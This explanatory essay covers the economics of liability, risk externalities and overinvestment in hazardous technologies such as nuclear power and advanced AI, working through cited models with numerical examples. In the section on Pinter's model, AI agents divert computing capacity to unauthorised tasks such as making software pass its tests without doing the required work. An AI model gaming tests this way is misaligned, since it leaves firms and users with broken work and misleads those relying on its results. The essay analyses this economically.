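# Why firms overinvest in hazardous technology when they bear only part of catastrophic losses

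## Externalities, expected losses and liability rules

A company that works with a hazardous technology, such as nuclear power, deep-sea drilling or advanced artificial intelligence, can cause accidents that hurt people who have no dealings with it. The share of the damage that the company must pay for affects how much of the technology it builds and how safely it operates. Economists and legal scholars have studied this connection since the 1960s, mostly through accident law, which determines when injured people can collect money from whoever caused the injury.

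Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of an electric utility that owns assets worth $100 million and is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. After an accident, the courts could take at most the $100 million, so the utility would lose the same amount whether the damage was $200 million or $5 billion. It may therefore build a plant that it would reject if it had to pay for all the damage, and it may then spend too little on making the plant safe.

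Nobody knows in advance whether the plant will fail, so economists work with the *expected loss*, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. In an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), a 10 per cent chance of owing $100,000 is an expected loss of $10,000. Someone who faced that gamble many times would pay about $10,000 a time on average. Economists call a firm risk-neutral if it regards the gamble and a certain bill for $10,000 as equally bad, and most of the basic theory assumes that firms are risk-neutral. For rare disasters, the average can look misleadingly small. A one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of a $100 billion accident is an expected loss of $10 million a year, although the actual loss in any year would be either zero or $100 billion.

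An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who take no part in it and isn't reflected in its price. Car exhaust pollutes the air for people who live beside the road, and the driver pays them nothing. Risk can be an externality too, even in years without an accident. The *risk externality* of an activity is the part of its expected loss that falls on people other than the firm that chose the risk. If an accident would cost $2 billion in all and the utility would lose its $100 million, the utility's *share borne*, written s, is one twentieth. The other nineteen twentieths of the expected loss are the risk externality.

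Customers are a partial exception. Shavell points out that buyers who know exactly how dangerous each firm's product is will count the danger as part of the price, so a firm that skimps on safety will lose them to a rival. Businesses that buy commercial freezers may know almost this much. People who live downwind of a reactor may not be customers, and so may be unable to respond to the danger by buying elsewhere.

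### Scale, care and timing

A firm in a hazardous business makes at least three choices. *Scale*, written q, is how much of the hazardous activity it undertakes, such as the number of reactors it runs or the miles its tanker trucks drive. Writers on accident law call this the activity level. *Care*, written x, is what the firm spends or does to make a given scale safer, such as putting an extra concrete shell around a reactor core. *Timing* is when the firm goes ahead. For example, a utility could open a plant now or wait two years for a survey of the ground underneath.

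The best level of care usually leaves some risk. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident would cost 100 and has a 15 per cent probability without precautions. Spending 3 on care lowers the probability to 10 per cent, which reduces the expected loss by 5. Spending another 3 lowers it only to 8 per cent, which reduces the expected loss by just 2. A sensible firm therefore spends only the first 3 and accepts a 10 per cent chance of an accident each time it engages in the activity. Doubling the activity doubles the expected loss, whatever level of care the firm takes.

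That is why scale needs separate treatment, and why a measure that corrects one choice can leave another wrong or make it worse. For example, if the utility bought full insurance, the premium would make it count the whole expected loss when deciding whether to build. But if the insurer could not tell how well the utility trained its operators, the utility would have less reason to train them well.

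### Liability rules and the Pigouvian tax

Under *strict liability*, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. A demolition company that takes every precaution still owes the price of a window that its blasting breaks. Under *negligence*, whoever causes harm pays only if they took less than the legally required care, called due care. A motorist who hits a cyclist despite driving as carefully as the courts require owes nothing.

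Either rule can produce the right amount of care. In the example where the right amount to spend is 3, a firm under strict liability pays for its precautions and for any accident. Its expected bill is 15 with no care, 13 with the first step and 14 with both, so it chooses the first step. Under negligence, if the courts set due care at that same step, a firm that takes it pays 3 and avoids liability, while a firm that does nothing still faces an expected bill of 15. The incentive is stronger under negligence because the last bit of required care removes the whole liability.

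Under strict liability a court has to measure only the harm, while under negligence it also has to determine what care the firm took and what care would have been worth taking.

A *Pigouvian tax*, named after the British economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed such taxes in the 1920s, is a charge equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of a firm whose pollution has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 million of harm. The tax is $10,000, the expected harm, and the firm pays it whether or not the harm occurs. A firm with only $100,000 can afford the tax, but after an accident it could pay at most a tenth of the damages. However, the government must estimate the expected harm beforehand, whereas a court applying strict liability can measure the actual harm after it occurs.

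### Why careful firms still do too much

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that under a negligence rule, even a firm able to pay any judgment will operate on too large a scale. A firm that takes due care escapes liability, so it has no reason to count the accidents that still happen when it decides how much to operate. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers all take care but some pedestrians are still hurt. Because the drivers owe them nothing, competition keeps fares down to the cost of running the cabs, and people take more rides than they would if fares included the cost of the injuries.

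Let b(q) be the benefit of the activity at scale q after ordinary production costs, x the care spent on each unit, p(x) the probability that a unit causes an accident, and h the harm. Society does best by maximising b(q) − q[x + p(x)h]. With care at its best level, x\*, scale should grow until one more unit brings a benefit of just x\* + p(x\*)h. For a careful firm under negligence, s is zero, however rich the firm. It therefore ignores p(x\*)h and expands until one more unit brings a benefit of only x\*. Because each extra unit is worth less than the one before, this leads to *overinvestment*, a scale above the one that maximises benefits minus all costs, including losses to outsiders.

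Shavell later gave a numerical example of this for a firm whose accidents hurt strangers. Each unit costs 10 to make. Taking care adds 2 to that cost and reduces the expected accident loss per unit from 9 to 3. Competition keeps the price equal to the firm's own costs. Five customers value a unit at 40, 20, 17, 13 and 11. The full cost of a unit made with care is 15, so only the first three should buy.

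| Rule | Does the firm take care? | Price | Units sold | Benefits minus all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | 15 | 3 | 32 |
| Negligence | Yes | 12 | 4 | 30 |
| No liability | No | 10 | 5 | 6 |

The ranking matches the general result Shavell proved in 1980 for accidents that hurt strangers. With these figures, negligence does nearly as well as strict liability because care removes most of the danger and the remaining loss is small. If the harm were ten times larger and nothing else changed, a unit made with care would cost society 42, more than any of the five customers thinks it is worth, so none should be produced. Under strict liability nobody would buy, but under negligence the price would still be 12, the firm would still sell four units, and costs would exceed benefits by 78. This flaw in negligence matters most for activities that stay very dangerous even when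 done with care.

Courts do not treat excessive scale as negligence, although in principle they could. Shavell thinks they don't because it would require too much information. To find that a firm had produced too much, a judge would have to weigh its production costs against the product's value to every buyer, which Shavell compares to setting output in a centrally planned economy.

Timing raises a similar difficulty. Shavell's models leave out timing, but he discusses how courts judge research into safety, which resembles the choice between launching now and investigating first. To find a firm negligent for failing to investigate, a court has to reconstruct how likely the research was to succeed, what success would have been worth and what the work would have cost, as things stood at the time. A drug company has little reason to look for a safer substitute if it expects that no court will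 ever learn it might have developed one. Starting to look could even create evidence that a plaintiff later uses against the company. Strict liability avoids this inquiry because the firm pays for every accident, including those it causes by launching too soon.

Several things weaken the case against negligence rules. Courts sometimes wrongly hold careful firms liable, so these firms bear some of the expected loss and have some reason to limit their activity. Courts can also demand more care than would otherwise be best. This raises the cost of each unit and reduces the scale of the activity, and Shavell finds it generally worthwhile when courts can adjust only the standard of care. A firm with little competition may already charge well above its costs and sell less, which counteracts the low price that negligence produces.

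A weakness of strict liability is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit how often they expose themselves to danger. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity. This problem matters for accidents between motorists and pedestrians, but it matters less near a reactor, where victims are exposed because they live nearby.

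Even so, negligence is the usual rule. American courts reserve strict liability for a short list of activities, including blasting, storing flammable liquids and transporting nuclear materials. Legal authorities generally justify the list by the unusual danger of these activities and seldom mention how strict liability affects their scale.

### Paying part of the loss

Even strict liability makes a firm face the whole expected loss only if the firm would actually have to pay it. A firm may be *judgment-proof*, like the utility, with assets and insurance too small to cover the damages a court could award. A statute may set a *liability cap*, a maximum on what the firm owes regardless of the harm, as a 1957 United States law did for nuclear accidents. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, as when a cancer could have come from a factory's pollution or something else. Other victims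 do not sue because a case would cost them more than they lost.

Bearing only part of a loss does not always distort a firm's choices. In Shavell's five-customer example, with the original harm, a strictly liable firm that pays only half of any loss still takes care, because care costs it 2 and saves it 3. The price is 13.50, and the same three customers buy as when the firm pays in full. If the firm pays only one fifth, care would save it 1.20, so it takes none, the price falls to 11.80 and a fourth customer buys. Benefits minus all costs fall from 32 to 14. Paying half does no harm here partly because care is all or nothing and there are only five buyers. Most firms can adjust more finely, so the example leaves open when bearing part of the loss leads to too much investment, and by how much.

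## Why a firm that bears part of the expected loss invests too much

A firm that pays less than the whole expected loss generally chooses too large a scale if it can adjust its scale in small steps, for example by running a plant a little longer or renting a few more computers. Simple algebra shows why, and by how much.

### Where the firm stops expanding

Let π(q) be the firm's profit at scale q before any accident costs, and let L(q) be the total expected loss at that scale, including the part that falls on outsiders. To keep to one choice, suppose the level of care is fixed. The firm pays the fraction s of the loss, so it picks the scale that maximises π(q) − sL(q). It keeps expanding as long as another unit adds more to its profit than to its own expected bill, and it stops where

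π′(q) = sL′(q).

Here π′(q) is the marginal profit (the extra profit from one more unit), and L′(q) is the marginal expected loss (the extra expected loss from that unit).

Suppose also that the firm's profit measures the whole benefit of the activity. Welfare, meaning benefits minus all costs, is then π(q) − L(q), which is highest where π′(q) = L′(q). At the scale the firm chooses, one more unit changes welfare by sL′(q) − L′(q), or −(1 − s)L′(q). This is negative if s is below 1 and the expected loss rises with scale, so the firm has gone past the best scale and a small cut would raise welfare.

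Suppose a firm that builds q units earns a profit of 100q − 5q² million dollars before accident losses. This profit peaks at 10 units. Each unit adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $50 billion accident, so it adds $50 million to the expected loss. The best scale is 5 units, where marginal profit, 100 − 10q, equals 50. A firm that bears a share s of the loss counts only 50s million dollars of expected loss per unit, so it builds 10 − 5s units. If it bears one fifth of the loss, it builds 9 units.

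Building 9 units instead of 5 raises the firm's expected profit, after its share of the losses, by $80 million, from $325 million to $405 million. It also raises outsiders' expected losses by $160 million, from $200 million to $360 million. Expected welfare, the firm's profit minus outsiders' losses, therefore falls from $125 million to $45 million.

| Share borne (s) | Scale chosen | Chance of an accident | Welfare ($ million) | Shortfall ($ million) |
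|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5% | 125 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.6% | 120 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.75% | 93.75 | 31.25 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.9% | 45 | 80 |
| 0 | 10 | 1% | 0 | 125 |

The shortfall is $125(1 − s)² million. Because the share of the loss that the firm doesn't bear is squared, the shortfall is small when that share is small. The units such a firm adds just beyond the best scale are worth nearly as much as they cost. Raising s from 0.8 to 1 gains only $5 million, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 gains almost $49 million. In the last row of the table, expected losses equal the entire $500 million profit.

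How much the firm overinvests also depends on how quickly its marginal profit falls as it invests more. In this example, marginal profit falls by 10 with each unit. If it fell by 20, the firm with s = 0.2 would overinvest by 2 units instead of 4.

### The four premises

The result depends on four premises:

1. The firm bears less than the whole expected loss.
2. The expected loss grows with scale.
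3. The firm's profit equals the benefit to society.
4. The firm knows the risk and responds to it.

Premise 1 holds for a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it could do, or whose liability the law caps. It can even hold for a firm that an accident would ruin. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, in which each company loses D in a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. The leader weighs the prize against its own loss of D, although the two companies would lose 2D in total. Because it bears only half of their combined loss, it will deploy for too small a prize. Premise 3 fails when a technology benefits people whom the firm cannot charge, and the firm then tends to build too little.

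Premise 2 may not hold. Suppose the chance of the $50 billion accident in the worked example were 1.2 per cent however many units the firm built. The expected loss would be $600 million, more than the activity could earn, so nobody should start. A firm that bears one fifth of the loss would expect to pay $120 million and would build 10 units. Building 9 instead would not reduce the danger. The firm's only mistake would be starting, as may be true of the utility considering a nuclear plant in Shavell's example.

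The problem is harder when doing more of the hazardous activity can also lower the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a period of rapid progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. More research on stronger models shortens this period. Some of the danger builds up each month a powerful system is in use, and some comes with each gain in capability. Slowing down adds months of exposure, but it also gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive.

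If the monthly danger is the only danger and stays constant, and safety knowledge accumulates at the same pace whatever the speed of research, slowing down adds dangerous months at the end. L′(q) is then negative, and a firm that bears part of the loss goes too slowly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) summarises a related result from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), that faster technological development can lower total risk when standing still is itself dangerous. In Gan's main calibration, however, delay makes a catastrophe less likely, because a month of safety research removes about 8 per cent of the danger still ahead and most of the danger comes late. Gan took the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are judgements rather than measurements. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the period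 does, which favours finishing quickly.

### Firms that misjudge the risk

A firm can satisfy both parts of Premise 4 and still be far too large. In the worked example, the firm with s = 0.2 cuts its scale from 10 to 9 because of the risk, which is still well above 5. A firm's visible caution is therefore poor evidence that it is counting the whole loss.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, finds the same pattern in a model of cyber risk. In the model, firms gain from giving AI systems wide access to their data and workflows, but that access makes a breach more damaging. Firms can also spend money on security. A breach costs society 1 + e times what it costs the firm, so the firm bears 1/(1 + e) of the loss. In an illustration for financial services, e is 1, so the firm bears half. It would choose a deployment level of 4 if breaches cost nothing, but it chooses 1.84 because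 of the risk. A regulator who could limit deployment but not control security spending would choose 0.26.

According to Choi's formula, a regulator who controlled both security and deployment would allow deployment of about 0.53. Outsiders' losses justify more security than the firm buys, and better security makes a little more deployment worthwhile. Choi derived the severity of breaches from IBM's figures on breach costs but assumed the value of e, so the ranking of these numbers is more reliable than their exact values.

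A firm may also think its technology is safer than it is. If the firm in the worked example believes the chance of an accident is half the true figure, it counts only $25 million of harm per unit, even if it must pay for all the harm. It then builds 7.5 units, as a well-informed firm that bears half the loss would. If it also bears only one fifth of the loss, it builds 9.5 units, and welfare falls to about $24 million. To bring a firm that underestimates the risk by half down to the best scale of 5 units through liability alone, a court would have to charge it twice the harm. A firm that overestimates the risk makes the opposite error, so one that bears a fifth of the loss and believes the risk is five times its true size would build 5 units by coincidence.

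Such errors are hard to correct because accidents are rare. If the chance of disaster is 0.9 per cent, nearly every firm will avoid one, including those that have badly underestimated the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes another source of overconfidence. Checking the work of AI agents takes scarce human time, so firms are tempted to have other AI systems do it. If the checker and the agent have similar designs, they tend to miss the same mistakes, and a clean report reassures the firm more than it should. The argument comes from a model, and the paper does not estimate how often this happens.

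The firm's beliefs also affect how much it builds under a tax. When s is 0.2, a Pigouvian tax of $40 million per unit would cover outsiders' expected losses, and the firm would pay it whatever it believed about the risk. But the firm would still count only half of its own expected loss of $10 million per unit, so it would build 5.5 units. Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) also found that taxes fall short when developers hold different beliefs about risk, as Gan notes in the paper on compute.

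### Adopting a new technology too early

A firm can also adopt a technology too soon, which the worked example doesn't cover. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study when each sector of an economy should switch from an old technology to a faster-improving one, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Schools that rely on language models, for instance, might be unable to give them up even after the models proved harmful to learning.

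As years pass without a disaster, people have reason to think one is less likely. This makes waiting valuable, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do least harm. A sector should switch to it when the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it in a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is to happen soon, the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the damage it would then suffer.

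A private firm makes the same calculation but replaces the full damage, δ, with the part it bears, γ, so its share of the damage is γ/δ. Because γ is smaller than δ, the firm is willing to switch earlier.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial probability that a disaster will ever happen is 20 per cent, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and firms bear all of it in the safest sector but only about 45 per cent in the most dangerous. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, it takes about 40 years to reach every sector on the best path. Solving the model's equations for private firms gives about 30 years. With a growth advantage of 1.8 points, the best path takes almost 60 years and private firms take about 40.

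A better technology should spread more slowly, because the damage it can do grows with its power, which makes being stuck with it worse. More of its benefits also lie far in the future, where a few years' delay matters less. But when a disaster would do only small damage relative to output, faster growth means the technology should spread faster.

Private firms can also adopt the technology in the wrong order across sectors. For example, disinformation on social media might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A tax on use can correct both the speed and the order of adoption if the government sets a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms there ignore. A single rate can delay adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first. Where separate rates are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous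 sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

These long delays depend on an assumption that favours waiting, namely that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help society learn, or might itself add to the risk. Gans (2025), as summarised by Gan, finds that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. If so, private firms would adopt too early by less than the 10 or 20 years in this illustration, though they would still ignore part of the damage.

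### Paying to check what AI agents do

Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out care. The model by Catalini and colleagues includes it as money that firms spend on checking the work of AI agents. A firm chooses how many agents to run and how much to spend on verification. Unverified work by agents whose goals differ from the firm's can do harm, and the firm pays a price ℓ, called the "priced liability wedge", for each unit of that harm. This price covers insurance requirements, legal penalties and damage to reputation, and it plays much the same role as s. When ℓ equals the full social cost of a unit of harm, the firm bears the full cost of the harm it causes.

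The firm spends on verification until another dollar of checking saves it a dollar of liability. It therefore checks more when ℓ is higher and when it runs more agents, and it checks less when the agents' goals are closer to its own. As ℓ approaches zero, verification falls to the lowest feasible level. Firms then use agents for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive for people to check, and outsiders bear most of the risk. A firm that bears a small share of the loss therefore takes too little care and operates at too large a scale.

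The collapse in verification comes from a simplified version of the firm's problem that leaves out sales. In the fuller version, the firm's output also depends on how much of the agents' work people can verify, so a firm whose customers pay for reliable work has some reason to check it even when ℓ is zero. That motive weakens when the harm falls on people who are not customers or appears long after the sale.

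### Overinvestment in AI capacity

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), written at the Bank for International Settlements, gives a more detailed account of overinvestment. Firms in this model buy computing capacity and give it to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as making software pass its tests without doing what the firm needs. The agent's objective combines the firm's profit with a score from the unauthorised task, and the owner cannot directly control the split. The more capacity agents across the economy divert to such tasks, the more likely a common loss is to destroy part of everyone's output.

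A firm's owners suffer from the common loss along with everyone else. But each firm is so small that its own capacity hardly affects the probability of a disaster, so it takes that probability as given. However much it would lose in a disaster, it bears almost none of the expected loss that its own expansion adds.

Pinter divides the gap between the social and the private return on extra capacity into three terms:

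- **The price term.** A single owner works out the return on new capacity at the current wage. When all owners expand, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful AI work needs labour, so it becomes less profitable, and agents divert more of the new capacity. The higher wages only move income from owners to workers, and the cost to society is the extra diversion.
- **The incentive term.** More diversion makes the common loss more likely, so firms expect to keep less of their profit. The agents' scores do not fall in the same way. Useful work therefore counts for less in their objective, and they divert still more.
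- **The direct-risk term.** More diversion raises the chance that people lose part of their income. This is the closest of the three to the risk externality in the worked example.

If agents divert some capacity and the feedback between risk and diversion is weak enough to die out, all three terms are negative, so a small coordinated cut in capacity raises welfare. In Pinter's numerical illustration, private owners install 1 unit of capacity, while the best amount is about 0.86. At the private choice, the marginal cost of capacity is 0.200 and its marginal benefit to society is 0.141, in units of household utility. If owners hire workers before the agents divide up the capacity, the price term disappears, but the other two still make investment excessive. If the feedback is strong enough to build on itself, a small increase in capacity would raise welfare instead.

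These figures illustrate the direction of the effect, and Pinter's attempt to find realistic ones shows how little anyone knows about its size. He asked four language models for plausible values for a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their twelve central assessments implied that agents would divert between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity and that the chance of a common loss was between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. The feedback from risk to diversion was very small. But the models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which implied that the chance of a common loss was about 68 and 83 per cent. Guesses by language models are weak evidence about the true risk, but owners who relied on different guesses could hardly all satisfy premise 4.

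Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for software that does not work. Requiring every firm to verify more does not always help. As useful production grows, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and offsets some of the improvement. Owners would buy slightly too much verification if there were no common risk, but with that risk they could buy either too much or too little.

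Moving a little money from capacity to verification does help, under the same condition of weak feedback. Firms have less capacity, but their agents divert less of it, so useful output stays about the same. Less diversion lowers the chance of a common loss, which encourages more useful work. A rule that only required more safety spending would not produce this gain, which also depends on firms cutting capacity.

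The market can also invest too little. Pinter extends the model to an economy that combines software with consumer devices, and both industries use AI agents. If device makers expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful software work then pays better, so the software agents shift some of their capacity back to it. Device makers ignore this benefit when they decide how much to invest.

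In the numerical example, software agents divert about 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents only 0.25 per cent. Expanding software capacity increases total diversion and lowers welfare. Expanding device capacity reduces total diversion slightly and raises welfare, so premise 2 fails for device makers. About 94 per cent of that welfare gain comes from the price term, and very little from the lower risk.

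Pinter tried 27 versions of the example with different scores for the agents' unauthorised tasks. A small expansion of device capacity raised welfare in 25 of them, although it reduced total diversion in only 14. The exception disappears when producers can easily substitute devices for software, because the price of software then rises too little to draw its agents back to useful work. The exception also applies to one industry rather than to AI capacity as a whole. A charge on device capacity alone lowered welfare in the main example, but a small equal charge on both industries raised it in all 27 versions.

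## When benefits to others offset losses to others

The worked example assumed that the firm's profit measures everything its activity is worth to society, which is rarely true of new technology. Rivals copy an invention, other industries build on it, and competition passes much of the gain to customers through lower prices. A *spillover* is a benefit to others from a firm's investment that the firm cannot charge for. Pinter's device makers produce something similar when their expansion draws software agents back to useful work. A firm that ignores spillovers has reason to invest too little, which may cancel its reason to invest too much.

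### The offset condition

Let B(q) be the spillover at scale q, minus any profit that the firm merely takes from its rivals. Welfare is now π(q) + B(q) − L(q). The firm ignores B(q), so it still stops expanding where π′(q) = sL′(q). At that scale, one more unit changes welfare by

B′(q) − (1 − s)L′(q).

The firm has overinvested only if the marginal expected loss it does not bear, (1 − s)L′(q), exceeds the marginal benefit it does not capture, B′(q). If the uncaptured marginal benefit is larger, the firm has underinvested, even if outsiders bear nearly all of the expected loss.

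In the worked example, the firm with s = 0.2 escapes $40 million of the $50 million expected loss from each unit, and builds 9 units instead of 5. If each unit also gives outsiders a $40 million benefit that the firm cannot charge for, the best scale rises to 9, which the firm already chooses. A firm that bore the whole loss would still build only 5 units, and welfare would be $325 million instead of $405 million.

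The match is a coincidence. With a spillover of $20 million per unit, the best scale would be 7 units, so the same firm would build 2 too many. With a spillover of $60 million per unit, the best scale would be 11 units, but even a firm that paid nothing for accidents would stop at 10.

### How much of the benefit innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations. He inferred their share from how far productivity gains raised profits rather than lowering prices. Using data on American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001, he concluded that innovators at first kept about 7 per cent of the gain, and that their extra profit then shrank by about 20 per cent a year as competitors caught up, while customers went on benefiting.

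Nordhaus's figure implies that, averaged over the whole economy, other people gain about $44 for every dollar an innovator keeps. Gains that large would offset a very large risk externality, but the offset condition concerns the next unit built by one firm, whose benefits to others may differ from the average.

Early figures for AI also suggest that users gain much more than vendors earn from them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user wanted about $124 and the median user about $11. The average implies a total of $172 billion a year across all adult users, while the main vendors' worldwide revenue from consumers was about $14.2 billion in 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page updating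 the estimate, *What is generative AI worth?*, put the annual benefit at $183 billion in July 2026, although the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

Even if all of the $14.2 billion had come from Americans, vendors would have received only about 8 per cent of the combined value, before costs. The comparison leaves out what businesses pay for AI, what they gain from it, and harms to other people. It also relies on hypothetical answers.

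A bigger problem for the offset argument is that the survey asked people about losing every AI tool at once. One more model from one developer is worth much less, because most users could switch to another model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used several tools didn't value access significantly more than other people did, which suggests the tools are close substitutes.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured this competition on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. A leading model version loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks and 96 per cent within a year. Newer versions from rival companies take about four fifths of the lost share. Much of a new model's revenue is therefore taken from rivals, which is a gain to the developer but not to society.

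They still conclude that AI developers invest too little, but their calculation includes no accident losses. Under their assumptions about demand, the profit a developer takes from rivals equals three quarters of the benefit that buyers receive without paying, which leaves only a quarter of that benefit to offset a risk externality. Nordhaus's finding probably carries over to AI in direction, but the spillover from one more model is much smaller than the totals suggest. The main exception would be a model that speeds up science or economic growth as a whole.

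### Growth against existential risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of human extinction society should accept in return for much faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the risk figure for illustration.

Another year of use is worthwhile as long as the extra growth, g, exceeds the annual risk, δ, multiplied by the value of a year of life, v. Jones measures v in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Society should stop when

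v = g/δ,

which in this case is when v reaches 10. As people grow richer they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption, so v rises. How fast it rises depends on a number called γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

If γ is 1, v reaches 10 only after 40 years of AI growth. By then, consumption is 55 times higher and society has accepted a total extinction risk of one in three. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is only 5, so society should never start.

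In a second model, society takes the whole risk on the day it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Faster growth alone justifies little risk when γ is 2 or more. For γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise the limit on acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent, because consumption can add only so much to people's well-being. Longer lives can justify more risk because they are the same kind of good that extinction would destroy.

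These results partly support the objection, because a large enough benefit to others can justify a high risk. But the limits range from 2 to 57 per cent, depending on assumptions that nobody can check. They also describe the risk society should accept when it counts everyone's gains and losses. A firm compares its own profit with its own share of the loss, and nothing in the model would make it stop at the same limit.

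### Learning by releasing

If a technology is harmful, releasing it early can also let everyone learn this sooner. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024; journal version 2025), Gans studies a planner who chooses how widely to release AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, a wider release in the first period makes the planner more likely to find out before the second.

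For example, suppose a full release brings benefits of $100 million in each of two periods, but there is a 40 per cent chance that it also does $300 million of harm in each. Over one period, the release loses $20 million on average. But the planner can withdraw a harmful product after the first period and keep a safe one, so the second period is worth $60 million on average. Over both periods, the release gains an average of $40 million, ignoring any discount for the delay.

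If nobody can withdraw the product, a full release loses $20 million in each period and the planner should not release it at all. If the chance of harm is slightly lower, at 35 per cent, the best choice is to release the product to just under half of its potential users and expand if no harm appears. Such a trial can be worthwhile even if it is permanent for the people who take part.

The case for fast adoption disappears if researchers can find the harm without releasing the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning", and Acemoglu and Lensman assume something close to it when they recommend slow adoption. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and buildings, but less well where the harm depends on how millions of people change their behaviour, as with social media.

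Gans's planner withdraws the product as soon as it proves harmful, but a firm may not. In the example, a firm that earns the whole $100 million and bears one fifth of the $300 million harm still makes $40 million a period from a product it knows is harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman rule this out by assuming that firms bear enough of the damage to switch back whenever they can, and they note that the outcome would otherwise be even worse. So early release is a good way to learn only if someone has the power and the incentive to reverse it.

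When losses are irreversible, investing too little is also easier to correct than investing too much. A society that builds too little this year can build more next year, and it loses only the benefits it would have had in the meantime. Extinction would destroy all later benefits as well. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk when AI's only benefit is higher consumption. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent.

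Delay can also cause irreversible losses, because people die while waiting for a cure. If AI also halves the death rate, the same extra weight on the future raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 per cent.

However, that figure comes from a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that waiting until the risk is lower may be better. In his example, halving the death rate would save one person in 200 each year. Judged only by the lives of people now alive, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point.

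### Why the errors do not cancel in care

Spillover benefits that depend only on how many units a firm builds can lead it to build the right number, but they give it no reason to take more care. For each unit, society does best when the firm minimises x + p(x)h, where x is the cost of care and p(x)h is the expected loss. The firm instead minimises x + sp(x)h, because it bears a share s of the loss. The spillover appears in neither sum, so a firm with s below 1 still takes too little care.

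Suppose the firm in the worked example could halve the chance of an accident by spending $15 million per unit. This would reduce the expected loss by $25 million per unit, for a net gain to society of $10 million. A firm that bears one fifth of the loss would save only $5 million, so it would not spend the money. The table shows the outcomes of four policies when each unit has a spillover of $40 million.

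| Policy | Does the firm take the precaution? | Units built | Welfare ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm pays one fifth of the loss | No | 9 | 405 |
| The firm pays the whole loss | Yes | 6 | 420 |
| The firm pays one fifth, and the law requires the precaution | Yes | 8 | 480 |
| The firm pays the whole loss and receives a subsidy of $40 million per unit | Yes | 10 | 500 |

Nine units is the right scale for a firm that works carelessly, but welfare is well below what it would be if the firm worked carefully. Welfare is slightly higher under full liability, even though the firm then builds only 6 units when the best scale is 10.

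The best result requires both a subsidy equal to the spillover and a charge equal to the harm. The firm receives the subsidy for every unit whether or not there is an accident, so the subsidy does not reduce its incentive to prevent one. Governments already reward spillovers through research grants, prizes and tax credits. But they can only guess at the size of the spillover, and the taxes that fund a subsidy have costs that the example leaves out.

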